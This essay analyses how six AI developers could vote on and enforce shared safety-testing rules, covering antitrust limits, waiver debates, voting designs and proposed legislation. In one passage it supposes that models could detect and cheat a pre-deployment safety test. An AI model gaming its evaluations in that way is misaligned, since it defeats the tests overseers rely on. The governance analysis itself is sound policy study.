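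The developers might not agree to the procedure that best satisfies ANSI, because it could let outsiders outvote them. They can choose another, since no law requires a private body to seek ANSI's approval. But a 2004 federal law limits the antitrust liability of standards bodies that follow the principles in Circular A-119. If such a body notifies the government of its activities, courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason, and it pays only actual damages, not triple, if it loses. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part.

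A company that did not sign can also be harmed. In 1961, the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue after an industry association refused its burner a seal of approval and gas suppliers refused to provide gas for it. Fir could make a similar complaint if the authority refused to approve its model and Google then stopped selling Fir computing power for that model.

### The argument over a waiver

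In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow one to let developers coordinate on safety measures, and reports doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

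OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a different position in public, saying the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a general slowdown, so his statement could be consistent with Amodei's position on pacing.

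The case for a waiver starts with companies' fear of lawsuits. An article in Lawfare argues that even the perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company from cooperating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the work that could suffer. Another Lawfare article argues that developers will keep giving up a little safety until they have a lawful way to coordinate.

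Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of an agreement. Subscribers filed a class action on 18 September. The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and similar behavior is not enough. Several executives endorsing a slower pace on the same day at most suggests an agreement. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay would be hard to challenge if each company decided alone, but a recorded vote would establish that there was an agreement.

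Most antitrust officials who have spoken about an antitrust waiver oppose it or think it unnecessary. Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect today's leaders from new competitors. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

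Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also suggested that the existing law was adequate. He offered to meet any developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which both agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. It can also issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

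Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, is more worried about AI than Khan is, and doubts that suing after the damage will be enough. But he thinks a simple agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because companies will choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which is probably well below the best amount for society. He prefers a properly constructed standards body, possibly with government members, whose participants could agree not to deploy a product it had identified as unsafe.

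Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they offer a structure for safety talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington", so they do not want the companies to stop discussing safety.

US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg's source said that the Banks–Schiff text had been included. As described, the proposal would help Alder warn Fir about an attack, but it would not protect a vote to delay Fir's model.

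The debate continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published answers from unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another said *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to withdraw.

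Opponents of an antitrust waiver are more convincing on shared tests and warnings, which existing law can allow if the procedure is fair. Their argument is weaker for a joint limit on the pace of development. Guidance would not stop a private lawsuit, and Kanter's point that each company can be careful alone does not help if the companies are right that pausing alone mostly hands the lead to a rival. Felstead prefers a law requiring every developer to stop at specified capability levels. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, but he thinks such a law is unlikely soon.

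### How the EU treats standards

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors contain a clearer test for standards. An agreement on a standard is normally lawful if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can access the standard on fair terms. Under the guidelines, the rules for allocating votes should also be fair and non-discriminatory.

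A shared safety commitment would have trouble meeting the condition that nobody has to comply, since the two-week test is meant to bind all six developers. That would not make the commitment illegal, but the developers would have to assess its actual effects on competition. If it did restrict competition, EU law would still allow it as long as consumers shared in its benefits, the restriction went no further than necessary, and competition was not eliminated. Safety benefits could count, but the developers would have to prove them.

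In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. AI developers that set a common test should therefore leave each member free to run a harder one.

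## Which voting rules limit blocking and keep developers in?

Competition law leaves the six developers a wide choice of voting rules, as long as the procedure is fair. Two proposals help to compare the options. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson want the first, the two-week test, but Elm and Fir do not. A year later, everyone except Alder wants to exempt models that a developer does not intend to sell. Both proposals fail under unanimity and pass if four votes are enough.

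Someone who wants better testing would like the first to pass, the second to fail, and all six developers to sign. Five more complex rules might come closer to that than unanimity or a four-vote rule. No AI agreement is known to use any of them, so the evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments and other organisations.

### Different thresholds for principles and details

The developers could divide their text into a core and an annex. The core would require each developer to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before its staff use it. The annex would name the test, which for now is the 500 prompts. Changing the core would take six votes, and changing the annex would take four.

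When someone proposes a change, the members first decide which part it belongs to and then vote under that part's rule. The two-week test replaces the test in the annex, so it passes by four votes to two. The exemption changes which models a developer has to test, and the core covers that, so Alder can block it. This is the result a supporter of testing wants, but it depends on where the drafters put the list of models. If they had put the list in the annex, the exemption would pass with five votes.

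Fir would worry about how much its rivals could put into the annex, since the four that want a two-week test this year might want a three-month test next year. It could ask for a limit in the core, such as a maximum of ten working days per test, which would allow the two-week test but nothing longer. A five-day limit would rule out the two-week test too, and the others could not raise the limit without Fir's vote. A lower limit preserves more of Fir's veto, so Fir may refuse to sign if the limit is high, and Alder may see little point in signing if it is low.

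The ozone treaty's distinction between adjustments and amendments works similarly. For AI, the closest proposals concern treaties between states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review plans to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want member states to meet at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it might need revision every couple of months.

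These plans separate a lasting rule from a number that has to change, but meeting yearly does not lower the threshold for approving a new number. If the states at that meeting had to agree unanimously, any one of them could keep the old number in place.

### A second majority, of independent members

Another option is to give votes to people outside the companies. The six developers could add five independent members, perhaps researchers and business customers, and require a double majority of four developers and three independents.

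The Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the programming language Rust, has a rule of this type. Its corporate members choose some of the directors, and the people who oversee the language's technical development elect five others, called Project Directors. Under the foundation's *Bylaws*, the board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. An ordinary decision then needs a majority of all the directors present, a majority of the corporate directors and a majority of the Project Directors.

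To change the bylaws, the board needs two-thirds of each group. For the five Project Directors, that rounds up to four, so any two directors can block a change that every company supports. They can also block it by staying away, because the vote is valid only if at least two-thirds of each group take part. The rule has not prevented all changes, since the board amended the bylaws in June 2023.

The Project Directors are less independent of the companies than the double majority might suggest. A Project Director may work for a corporate member if that company does not already employ another Project Director, so five member companies could employ all five. The bylaws treat two companies as one only if one controls more than half of the other's voting shares, or a third party controls both. Google's stake in Anthropic carries no votes, so under the same wording Google and Anthropic could each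 employ an independent member. The six developers would need a stricter definition, although many people who know how to test frontier models have probably worked for a frontier developer or been paid by one.

Under a double majority, the two-week test already has the four developers it needs and passes if three independents agree. Five developers support the exemption, but three independents can block it. Neither Fir nor Alder can block anything alone, so Alder would lose its guaranteed veto over the exemption and could only hope that the independents share its caution.

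Fir has the clearest reason to stay out, because it would lose its veto and could be outvoted by rivals and outsiders together. A leading developer might also object, since three independents could keep an obsolete test in force even if all six companies wanted to drop it.

The companies in the Rust Foundation risk much less than the six developers, who would be voting on tests that they must then run. The Foundation's bylaws do not oblige any member to use what it supports or endorses. Members also get at least 60 days' notice of a material change to its intellectual property policy, so they can resign before the change takes effect. The Rust example provides usable wording, but it is weak evidence that rival AI companies would accept such a rule.

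The closest AI proposal is Aarne and Petrie's, in which smaller states share approval. It groups the parties to an agreement, whereas the Rust design adds voters from outside the companies. Applying the Rust design to an agreement among developers means borrowing it from another setting.

### Voting no without using a veto

Under unanimity, Elm cannot vote against the two-week test without stopping it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for a rule with three options: yes, no and veto. A change passes if it gets enough yes votes and nobody vetoes it. If four yes votes were enough, Elm could vote no and the test would still pass, unless Fir vetoed it.

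The extra option is valuable when members know different things. In one example, only Alder, Birch and Cedar are voting, and each has tried the new test on one old model. The test is equally likely to be useful or useless, and each trial gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. All three want to adopt a useful test and reject a useless one, but they vote without comparing their results.

With three options, a developer whose trial went well votes yes and one whose trial went badly votes no. Two yes votes pass the test, so the group follows the majority of the trials, which gives the right answer 20 times in 27 (74%).

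Unanimity makes worse use of the same trials. If Cedar's trial went badly, its no vote matters only when Alder and Birch both vote yes, and their yes votes suggest that their own trials went well. Cedar should therefore sometimes ignore its own result. In the model's equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing its strategy, one with a bad trial votes yes about a third of the time. The group then gets the right answer only 65% of the time. (Bouton and colleagues write that unanimity leads to the right decision about 88% of the time in this example. The figure fits as a ratio, since 65 is about 88% of 74.)

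Bouton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no member does worse with the three options than with unanimity, whatever its evidence or interests. The result relies on members using the plain no. The model has a second equilibrium in which nobody uses it and the rule works exactly like unanimity, but they consider this equilibrium less plausible.

#### The experiment

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested the theory at the University of Bonn in 2012 and reported the results in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*. A computer secretly picked a blue jar or a red jar and showed each member of a nine-person group one ball from it. In each jar, 70% of the balls were the jar's colour. The group then voted on the colour of the jar, without talking, and every member earned more if the group was right. Red was equivalent to keeping the old text, so under unanimity the group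 chose blue only if all nine members voted for it.

The students played 50 rounds. In the last 25, groups were wrong 12.7% of the time with the veto option, 12.3% under simple majority and 38.3% under unanimity. The groups under unanimity made nearly all of their extra mistakes by sticking with red when most of their balls were blue, which in the example means rejecting good tests.

In another version, only one ball in 100 in the blue jar was red, compared with 30 in the red jar, so a single red ball was enough reason to choose red, whatever the other members had seen. Groups with the veto option were wrong 13.3% of the time and groups under unanimity 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups under simple majority were wrong 29.3% of the time, because the other members outvoted the few who had seen a red ball. A veto is therefore useful when one member may hold decisive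 evidence. For example, if only Elm had discovered that models could detect and cheat the two-week test, the group would benefit from letting Elm stop it.

#### Do the assumptions fit competitors?

Bouton and colleagues say their rule is useful when members share a goal to some extent, each member must have a veto, and something limits honest communication before the vote.

The doubtful condition is that the developers share a goal. All six may want to know whether a test detects dangerous behaviour, but the delay hurts Fir more than the rest. In the model, a member that prefers the old text whatever the evidence always vetoes, and the three options then do no better than unanimity. If each developer had an independent 20% chance of opposing a given change for its own reasons, whatever the evidence, all six would be open to persuasion in only 26% of votes, and the plain no could make a difference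 only in those.

The assumption that voters don't communicate before voting is more realistic, because rivals keep test results secret, possibly on their lawyers' advice. If they shared their results honestly and had the same goal, they could work out the answer before voting, and a unanimity rule would work just as well.

Developers may also care about how their own vote looks, which the basic model leaves out. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, show that unanimity can then work better than majority rule. Suppose the 500 prompts have become useless and the developers are voting on whether to drop them. Newspapers will praise any company that votes to keep a safety test. If four votes are enough to drop the prompts, Fir can tell the others in private that the prompts are useless, let them vote to drop them, and win praise for voting to keep them.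 Since every developer can do this, none can trust what the others say about the prompts. Under unanimity, the prompts are dropped only if Fir votes to drop them too, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

In Breitmoser and Valasek's laboratory experiment, between 20% and 26% of participants behaved this way under majority rule, and almost none did under unanimity. The experiment did not test a rule with a veto option, but voting no without using the veto would give Fir the same opportunity. A secret ballot would remove the praise, but it would also let a company veto anonymously.

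The three-option rule suits questions on which the developers' commercial interests are similar, such as which of two sets of prompts catches more failures. Fir would still block the two-week test. Every developer keeps its veto, so none has to stay out for fear that its rivals will outvote it, although Alder may think the agreement is too easy to block.

The UN Security Council has worked in a similar way for decades. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The UN Charter seems to require all five to vote in favour, but the Council came to accept that a permanent member could abstain without blocking a resolution. Bouton and colleagues cite a count in which more than 28% of resolutions from 1946 to 1997 passed without the explicit support of all five. Governments with a veto evidently do use a milder option when they have one, although many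 may have abstained for diplomatic reasons rather than because they were unsure of the facts.

Bouton and colleagues also suggest a version that would limit blocking by letting a change pass despite a set number of vetoes. If the six developers let changes pass despite one veto, Fir could not stop the two-week test alone, but Elm and Fir could stop it together. Bouton and colleagues conjecture that this version works as well as their main rule, but they have not proved it. They recommend the main rule to bodies such as NATO and the EU's Council, so applying it to AI developers goes beyond their recommendation.

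### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, changed its rules because governments were slow to accept amendments. Under its early conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had accepted it. As more countries joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the original convention had needed to take effect.

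The IMO's answer was "tacit acceptance", which treats silence as consent. Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force* reproduces the rule for most technical annexes of SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety. Once the members have adopted an amendment, governments have two years to object, though the responsible committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The amendment then takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

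The IMO still requires two-thirds of its members to explicitly accept changes to its founding convention, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Members adopted one set of changes in November 1993, and the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* records that it took effect nine years later. i-law lists another set, from December 2021, as not yet in force. Governments may have felt less urgency about these changes than about ship safety, so the voting rule probably does not explain the whole difference.

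The six developers might adopt the two-week test in January by four votes and give everyone until July to object. If more than a third object, which means at least three developers, the test fails. If only Elm and Fir object, it takes effect for all six. Blocking therefore takes three developers, just as it does under a plain four-vote rule. The deadline also saves companies less time than it saves governments, because a chief executive can sign an amendment in an afternoon, while a government may have to take it to a parliament.

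Counting objections by size, as SOLAS does with tonnage, could give a veto to any developer with half of the group's computing power.

#### What opt-outs rescue and what they empty

Some conventions also let a country opt out of an amendment. Under one convention reproduced on i-law, an amendment binds every party except those that declare, before it takes effect, that they do not accept it.

With this clause, Fir could reject the two-week test, keep running the 500 prompts and remain a member. That would be better for the others than losing Fir. On the strictness scale used earlier, the total would be 335 with five developers at 59 and Fir at 40, compared with 295 if Fir left.

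But an opt-out can make the amendment pointless. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson could have written the two-week test into their own policies without a vote. The amendment adds only the duty on Elm and Fir, the two companies that will opt out. If Damson agreed to the test only because its rivals would have to run it too, it may also opt out. The common text might then contain a strict test that binds only the companies that would have run it anyway.

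Opt-outs work even worse when a change loosens the text. If five developers adopt the exemption for unsold models, Alder can opt out and keep testing all of its own models, but its rivals can still skip the tests. An opt-out therefore protects Fir from a stricter rule much better than it protects Alder from a laxer one, so Alder has the most reason to stay out.

The drafters could limit the damage from opt-outs by allowing them only from stricter tests, ending each one after twelve months and requiring the company to publish its reasons. Fir would then get time to hire testers but no permanent exemption. The drafters could also let an amendment take effect only if at least four developers remain bound by it, a form of the minimum participation rule.

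#### Opponents move to an earlier vote

Counting silence as acceptance helps a change only after members have adopted it. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a draft set of fuel standards and emissions charges for large ships, was ready for adoption in October 2025, but members adjourned without adopting it. At a meeting in spring 2026, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the IMO has effectively shelved the vote planned for 4 December.

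Tacit acceptance may even have made adoption harder, because a government that expects to be bound by its silence has good reason to oppose a measure before it is adopted. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) reports that an American official warned that the organisation's future was under threat if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance". The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the United States had also threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, and that a group of oil producers insisted that any framework should rest on consensus.

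The tonnage rule gives some opponents another chance to block an amendment. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, writes that Liberia and Panama were among the countries supporting American efforts to examine other proposals, and that some of these countries represent a significant share of the world's tonnage. A developer that could not stop the two-week test after a vote would likewise have reason to delay the vote, so the charter would need to specify who can adjourn a meeting.

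Tacit acceptance and opt-outs come from treaties between states, and their use in a developers' agreement is again a transfer.

### Easier to tighten than to loosen

The developers could require four votes to tighten the text and six to loosen it. The two-week test would then pass, and Alder could block the exemption. No other rule considered here produces both results as directly.

Fir would have a strong reason not to sign. After it joined, any four rivals could make the rules stricter, and any one of them could stop the group from relaxing them. If a test turned out to be useless but slowed Fir down, Alder could block its removal just to keep Fir slow.

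The rule could also discourage developers that support testing from voting for new tests. Damson might see a 60% chance that a new test will reassure customers and earn it $2 million a year, and a 40% chance that the test will prove unreliable and cost it $4 million a year. If the group can drop an unreliable test after a year, Damson's expected gain over five years is $4.4 million (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4). If one rival can keep the test in place for all five years, Damson expects to lose $2 million (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so it should vote no. The test would then lack the fourth vote it needs, even though the rule was meant to favour stricter tests. The group could avoid this by adopting new tests for a one-year trial and requiring four votes to keep them afterwards.

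#### Who decides which way a change goes?

The main difficulty is that someone has to classify each change as tightening or loosening the text, and many changes do both. Even the two-week test is not a clear case. The 500 prompts might cover 50 subjects, whereas a tester who spends a day on each subject gets through only ten. A model that used to fail on one of the other 40 could now pass.

A change tightens the text if every model that passes the new test would also have passed the old one, and loosens it if every model that passed the old test would also pass the new one. If neither is true, the change does both, because it is stricter for some models and looser for others. For example, if the developers ran both tests on 40 existing models, 30 might pass the old test and 20 the new one, including two that failed the old one. The new test would be stricter overall, but the change would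 still both tighten and loosen the text. The trial would also cover only existing models, while the text has to apply to future ones.

The rule can fail depending on who decides whether a change tightens or loosens the text. If four votes are enough to decide, supporters of the exemption can call it a tightening, perhaps after adding a small new duty for models on sale. If any single member can insist that a change loosens the text, Fir can point to the 40 missing subjects and demand six votes for the two-week test, which brings back the need for unanimity.

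A stricter drafting rule would let four of the six developers add a requirement but need all six to remove one. The developers could then adopt the two-week test and keep the 500 prompts. The prompts take few resources to run, so this would do little harm at first. After ten years of new tests, the developers might be spending much of their time on obsolete ones, because any single member could block the removal of a test.

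The drafters could also create a separate class for changes that both tighten and loosen the commitments, with an approval threshold of five. A dispute over whether a change only tightens or does both would then matter less, because it would be about one extra vote instead of two. Fir could not block the two-week test alone by having it put in this class, though Elm and Fir could block it together. But if the exemption's five supporters added a minor duty to it and got it into the same class, it would pass over Alder's objection.

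Leaving a text unchanged can also loosen it. If better algorithms halve the computing power a given model needs each year, then after three years a fixed limit on computing power will allow models that would originally have needed eight times the limit. Lowering the limit might then only restore the original protection. Under the asymmetric rule, lowering it would take four votes, which is better than six, but three developers could still loosen the limit by refusing to update it.

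Some AI proposals contain a similar asymmetry without a voting rule. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that would prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". OpenAI's evolving limits on superintelligence would work similarly. In both cases, loosening the restrictions would depend on evidence rather than on more votes, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

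### Comparing the five rules

The developers could combine these designs. One plausible charter would let four developers change the tests in an annex, allow a member to opt out of a stricter test for a year, and require the independent members to agree before the group loosened anything. Fir might accept that because it would get time to adapt. Alder would have some protection against its rivals. The charter would need to define an annex, an independent member and a loosening, and a developer that lacked the votes could dispute any of those definitions.

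The table assumes the numbers above: four votes for an ordinary change, six for one that requires unanimity, and five independent members where there is a double majority.

| Rule | Who can still block | Who may stay out | Speed | Link to AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for core and annex | Any developer in the core; any three in the annex | Fir if the annex can contain almost anything; Alder if it can contain very little | Quick for the annex, slow for the core | Related: treaty proposals with regular reviews of a computing limit |
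| Double majority | Three developers or three independents | Fir, and any developer unwilling to let outsiders block a change | Slower, because two groups must agree | Related: shared approvals for smaller states; independent voters are a transfer |
| Majority with a veto option | Any developer | Perhaps Alder, if it expects too many vetoes | Quicker when members have doubts; no quicker when their interests conflict | Transfer from voting theory and UN practice |
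| Tacit acceptance with opt-outs | Any three developers; any developer can exempt itself | Alder, if its rivals can escape stricter tests | Fixed deadline after adoption, but opponents can delay adoption | Transfer from shipping conventions |
| Easier to tighten than to loosen | Any three for tightening; any developer for loosening | Fir | Quick to tighten and slow to loosen, with possible disputes over which is which | Related: bans that last until safety measures are adequate |

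## Can tests, fallback rules or outside bodies settle a blocked change?

Fir says it opposes the two-week test because the result depends too much on who runs it. It may believe this, or it may only want to avoid the delay, and the other developers can't tell which from its vote. They could have a laboratory check the claim, agree in advance that terms stricter than the old text will apply during a dispute, or let somebody outside the group decide.

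### Checking the reason for a veto

Suppose the charter lets a developer such as Fir veto a change on technical grounds, but the veto lapses unless a named laboratory confirms those grounds. To check Fir's claim, the laboratory has two teams separately test the same 20 old models. If their verdicts differ on four or more models, Fir's veto stands until someone improves the test.

This check would usually get the right answer. If the test is good enough that two teams would disagree about only 5% of models, the laboratory would wrongly uphold the veto about 2% of the time. If the test is so poor that they would disagree about 30% of models, the laboratory would wrongly dismiss the veto about 11% of the time. But 40 two-week tests would occupy ten teams for eight weeks, during which Fir would keep running the 500 prompts.

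John O'Hare's *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* describes a more elaborate system of this kind, which he designed for software. He considers organisations that all apply the same published rule. Each has private evidence that the rule is wrong in some cases, and none wants to share it with the others. In his main example, a European standard for spacecraft electronics lets a transistor carry up to 80% of its rated voltage, or less if a radiation test has found a lower safe limit. For one transistor rated at 90 volts, the 80% rule allows 72 volts, but in a NASA test, parts failed a little above 65 volts, and at the most demanding setting no voltage was safe. NASA published that result, but many test results stay private.

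O'Hare writes the published rule into a small neural network that all the organisations share. To change it, an organisation fills in a few fixed fields, such as the name of a part and a stricter voltage limit. The organisation's own software checks whether its records support the change. A neutral "acceptance body" then builds the edit itself, checks that it affects no other part, and tests the result on cases that no organisation chose. If the edit later proves wrong, the body can remove it without disturbing the rest.

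The organisations do not vote on edits. O'Hare let them veto each other's proposals in a pilot and found that a veto protected only the cases the objecting party had data about. It also gave away secrets. After nine proposals, one party could work out from the votes that another's private limit was about 37, when the true figure was 38. (Ordinary votes did badly in his work too, as mentioned earlier: a majority passed a harmful edit, and unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct one.)

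The six developers' votes would leak information in the same way. Suppose Fir's model refuses 486 of the 500 prompts, and Fir vetoes any pass mark above its own score. Alder knows the score is from 480 to 500. If Alder always proposes a mark in the middle of the remaining range, it can find the exact score in at most five votes.

### What carries over to safety commitments

O'Hare studied edits to shared decision software, not safety pledges, and no company took part. His evidence that the system works is also limited. On synthetic data, with 30 records per party, the edits raised decision accuracy from 91.7% to 96.6%, but he had drawn the corrections the parties needed to find from the set the system could express. The check on a party's evidence was weak, because when he shuffled the outcomes in the records so that they meant nothing, the software still proposed a change 76% of the time,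 against the 10% he had set as acceptable. Independent test cases should catch such mistakes, but he knows of no use for which they exist yet.

One part of the design would suit the developers well. A party that proposes an edit also submits a fingerprint of its records, a code that reveals nothing about them but would no longer match if they changed. The party discloses the records only in a dispute. If Fir submitted a fingerprint when it objected, its data would stay private unless somebody challenged the objection, and it could not substitute better evidence later.

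The design also avoids many disputes by confining each edit to one part. This approach wouldn't help with the two-week test, which has to bind all six developers. O'Hare reports that his system does poorly when all the parties need the same correction.

A rule that relies on evidence tends to favour strict texts. One failed transistor can show that a limit is too high. O'Hare calculates that engineers would need 22 parts, all of which survived, to show that a limit is needlessly low, and the largest batch in the reports he used had 15. AI tests have the same problem. One dangerous answer shows that a model's safeguards can fail, while 500 refusals in a row show only that the failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.6%. Alder would therefore find it easier to justify a stricter text than Fir would to justify a looser one.

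O'Hare suggests that a test house, a laboratory that sells such tests, could re-check disputed records, but he would not make it the judge because its business gives it a stake in the outcome. An AI evaluator that earned most of its income from Alder and Birch would have a similar stake when it examined Fir's objection.

A laboratory can settle only factual disputes. If Fir's real complaint is that the delay costs it $4 million, a finding that the test is reliable does not resolve it. If the charter accepted only technical objections, Fir would have a strong incentive to invent one. The charter could make the loser pay for the re-test, which would discourage weak claims but would also deter a small company more than a large one.

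### Approvals that expire

When the facts are clear and Fir still refuses, the others can try to make refusal less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with an extra processor that can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. States that did not trust each other could use such chips to enforce shared rules. At least k of the n parties would have to approve an update to the rules. Each update would expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback, so a state could not keep the current update forever by blocking the next one.

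How much this helps depends on how restrictive the baseline is and how many approvals a renewal needs. Suppose again that the text is at 40 on the six developers' strictness scale, but that their approval of it expires and the baseline is 95. If a renewal takes all six votes, Alder can hold out for 75 or more, as before. If it takes five, the others can do without Alder, but they need Birch, which prefers 70 and will refuse anything below 45. If it takes four, they can renew the text at 40 without either of them. So a higher approval threshold leads to a stricter text when the baseline is strict, whereas it prevented any tightening when the old text was the fallback.

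Aarne and Petrie argue that vetoes are worth accepting because they protect a state from rivals that might rewrite the rules against it. They similarly worry that if one bloc of states built the processors for another's chips, it might hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips. In one design they describe, each bloc supplies one of two processors and the chip locks down if the two disagree, which would give each bloc something like a physical veto.

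The argument against vetoes mentioned earlier is that the most risk-tolerant party largely determines how much risk everyone accepts. A restrictive baseline reduces this problem, because a risk-tolerant party that refuses every update ends up under stricter rules than it wanted. But it also lets the most cautious party get what it wants by refusing every update and waiting.

Aarne and Petrie consider extending existing rules when the parties disagree. For the developers, a single extension of perhaps 60 days would keep a missed meeting from causing a sudden jump from 40 to 95. Unlimited extensions, though, would put Fir back in its original position. The baseline in the chip proposal is also meant to serve as a bill of rights. A developers' version might guarantee that no lapse could force a company to withdraw a model its customers already use, and Fir would probably insist on a similar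 guarantee before signing.

### What could a contract copy?

Companies can easily write an expiry date, an approval threshold and a baseline into a contract, but the enforcement is harder to copy. A chip could apply the baseline automatically, whereas Fir would have to start running harder tests on the day the text lapsed, while it was losing sales.

Each of the six could leave a deposit with a trustee and forfeit it for a breach. If skipping the two-week test saves Fir $4 million and an auditor has a 40% chance of noticing, the deposit has to exceed $10 million for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. The auditor could achieve that 40% chance by checking only a sample of tests. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random one in 1,000 finished chips, which would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Similarly, if Fir faked ten test sessions, an auditor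 who re-checked a random one in 20 of its sessions would have a 40% chance of finding at least one fake.

The developers also have to choose a baseline that they would actually apply. A ban on using any new model until they agree would hurt all six, so they would be tempted to drop it when they had to enforce it, like the signers in Barrett's model who would rather carry on than punish a departure. It would also look to a court like an agreement to restrict output. A more believable baseline is a demanding test that an outside laboratory already runs and that two or three of the developers already pass.

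States might find it hard to replace a large stock of chips that enforce the rules. A company can usually leave a contract and may forfeit only its deposit, and a company that never signed has no deposit to lose.

### Letting outsiders decide

The six companies could appoint a panel to settle any change that fails. Suppose each side submits one version of the test and the panel has to choose between them. If the majority asks for two weeks and Fir offers no new test, the panel will probably choose two weeks, so Fir has a reason to offer something like five days. The majority has a similar reason not to ask for three months. But the companies would choose and pay the panel, and Fir could ignore a ruling as easily as it could ignore a vote.

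ARI (2026), a policy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, considers the technology too consequential for a laissez-faire approach and argues that no arrangement of private assurers can replace public authority. The White House accord has some official supervision but no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

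A regulator could update a safety text without the developers' consent, much as the AI Office can guide changes to the EU code. If the law required developers to follow the text, they could not avoid a change by refusing to sign.

### Amodei's case for a law

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks when they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The law would set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

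Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's argument that only a mandate can make every company comply. He wrote that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved safely, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public.

In the participation game described earlier, a developer that restrained itself was worse off by 2. A legal fine of more than 2 would make restraint worthwhile for each developer separately. If inspectors catch 40% of breaches, the fine would have to be more than 5. Nobody would have to threaten to cancel the agreement, and a developer that never agreed to the rules would pay the same fine.

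Anthropic's conduct also supports the argument. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before letting it work on future models, except for safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. The delay Anthropic has adopted alone is therefore less than a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

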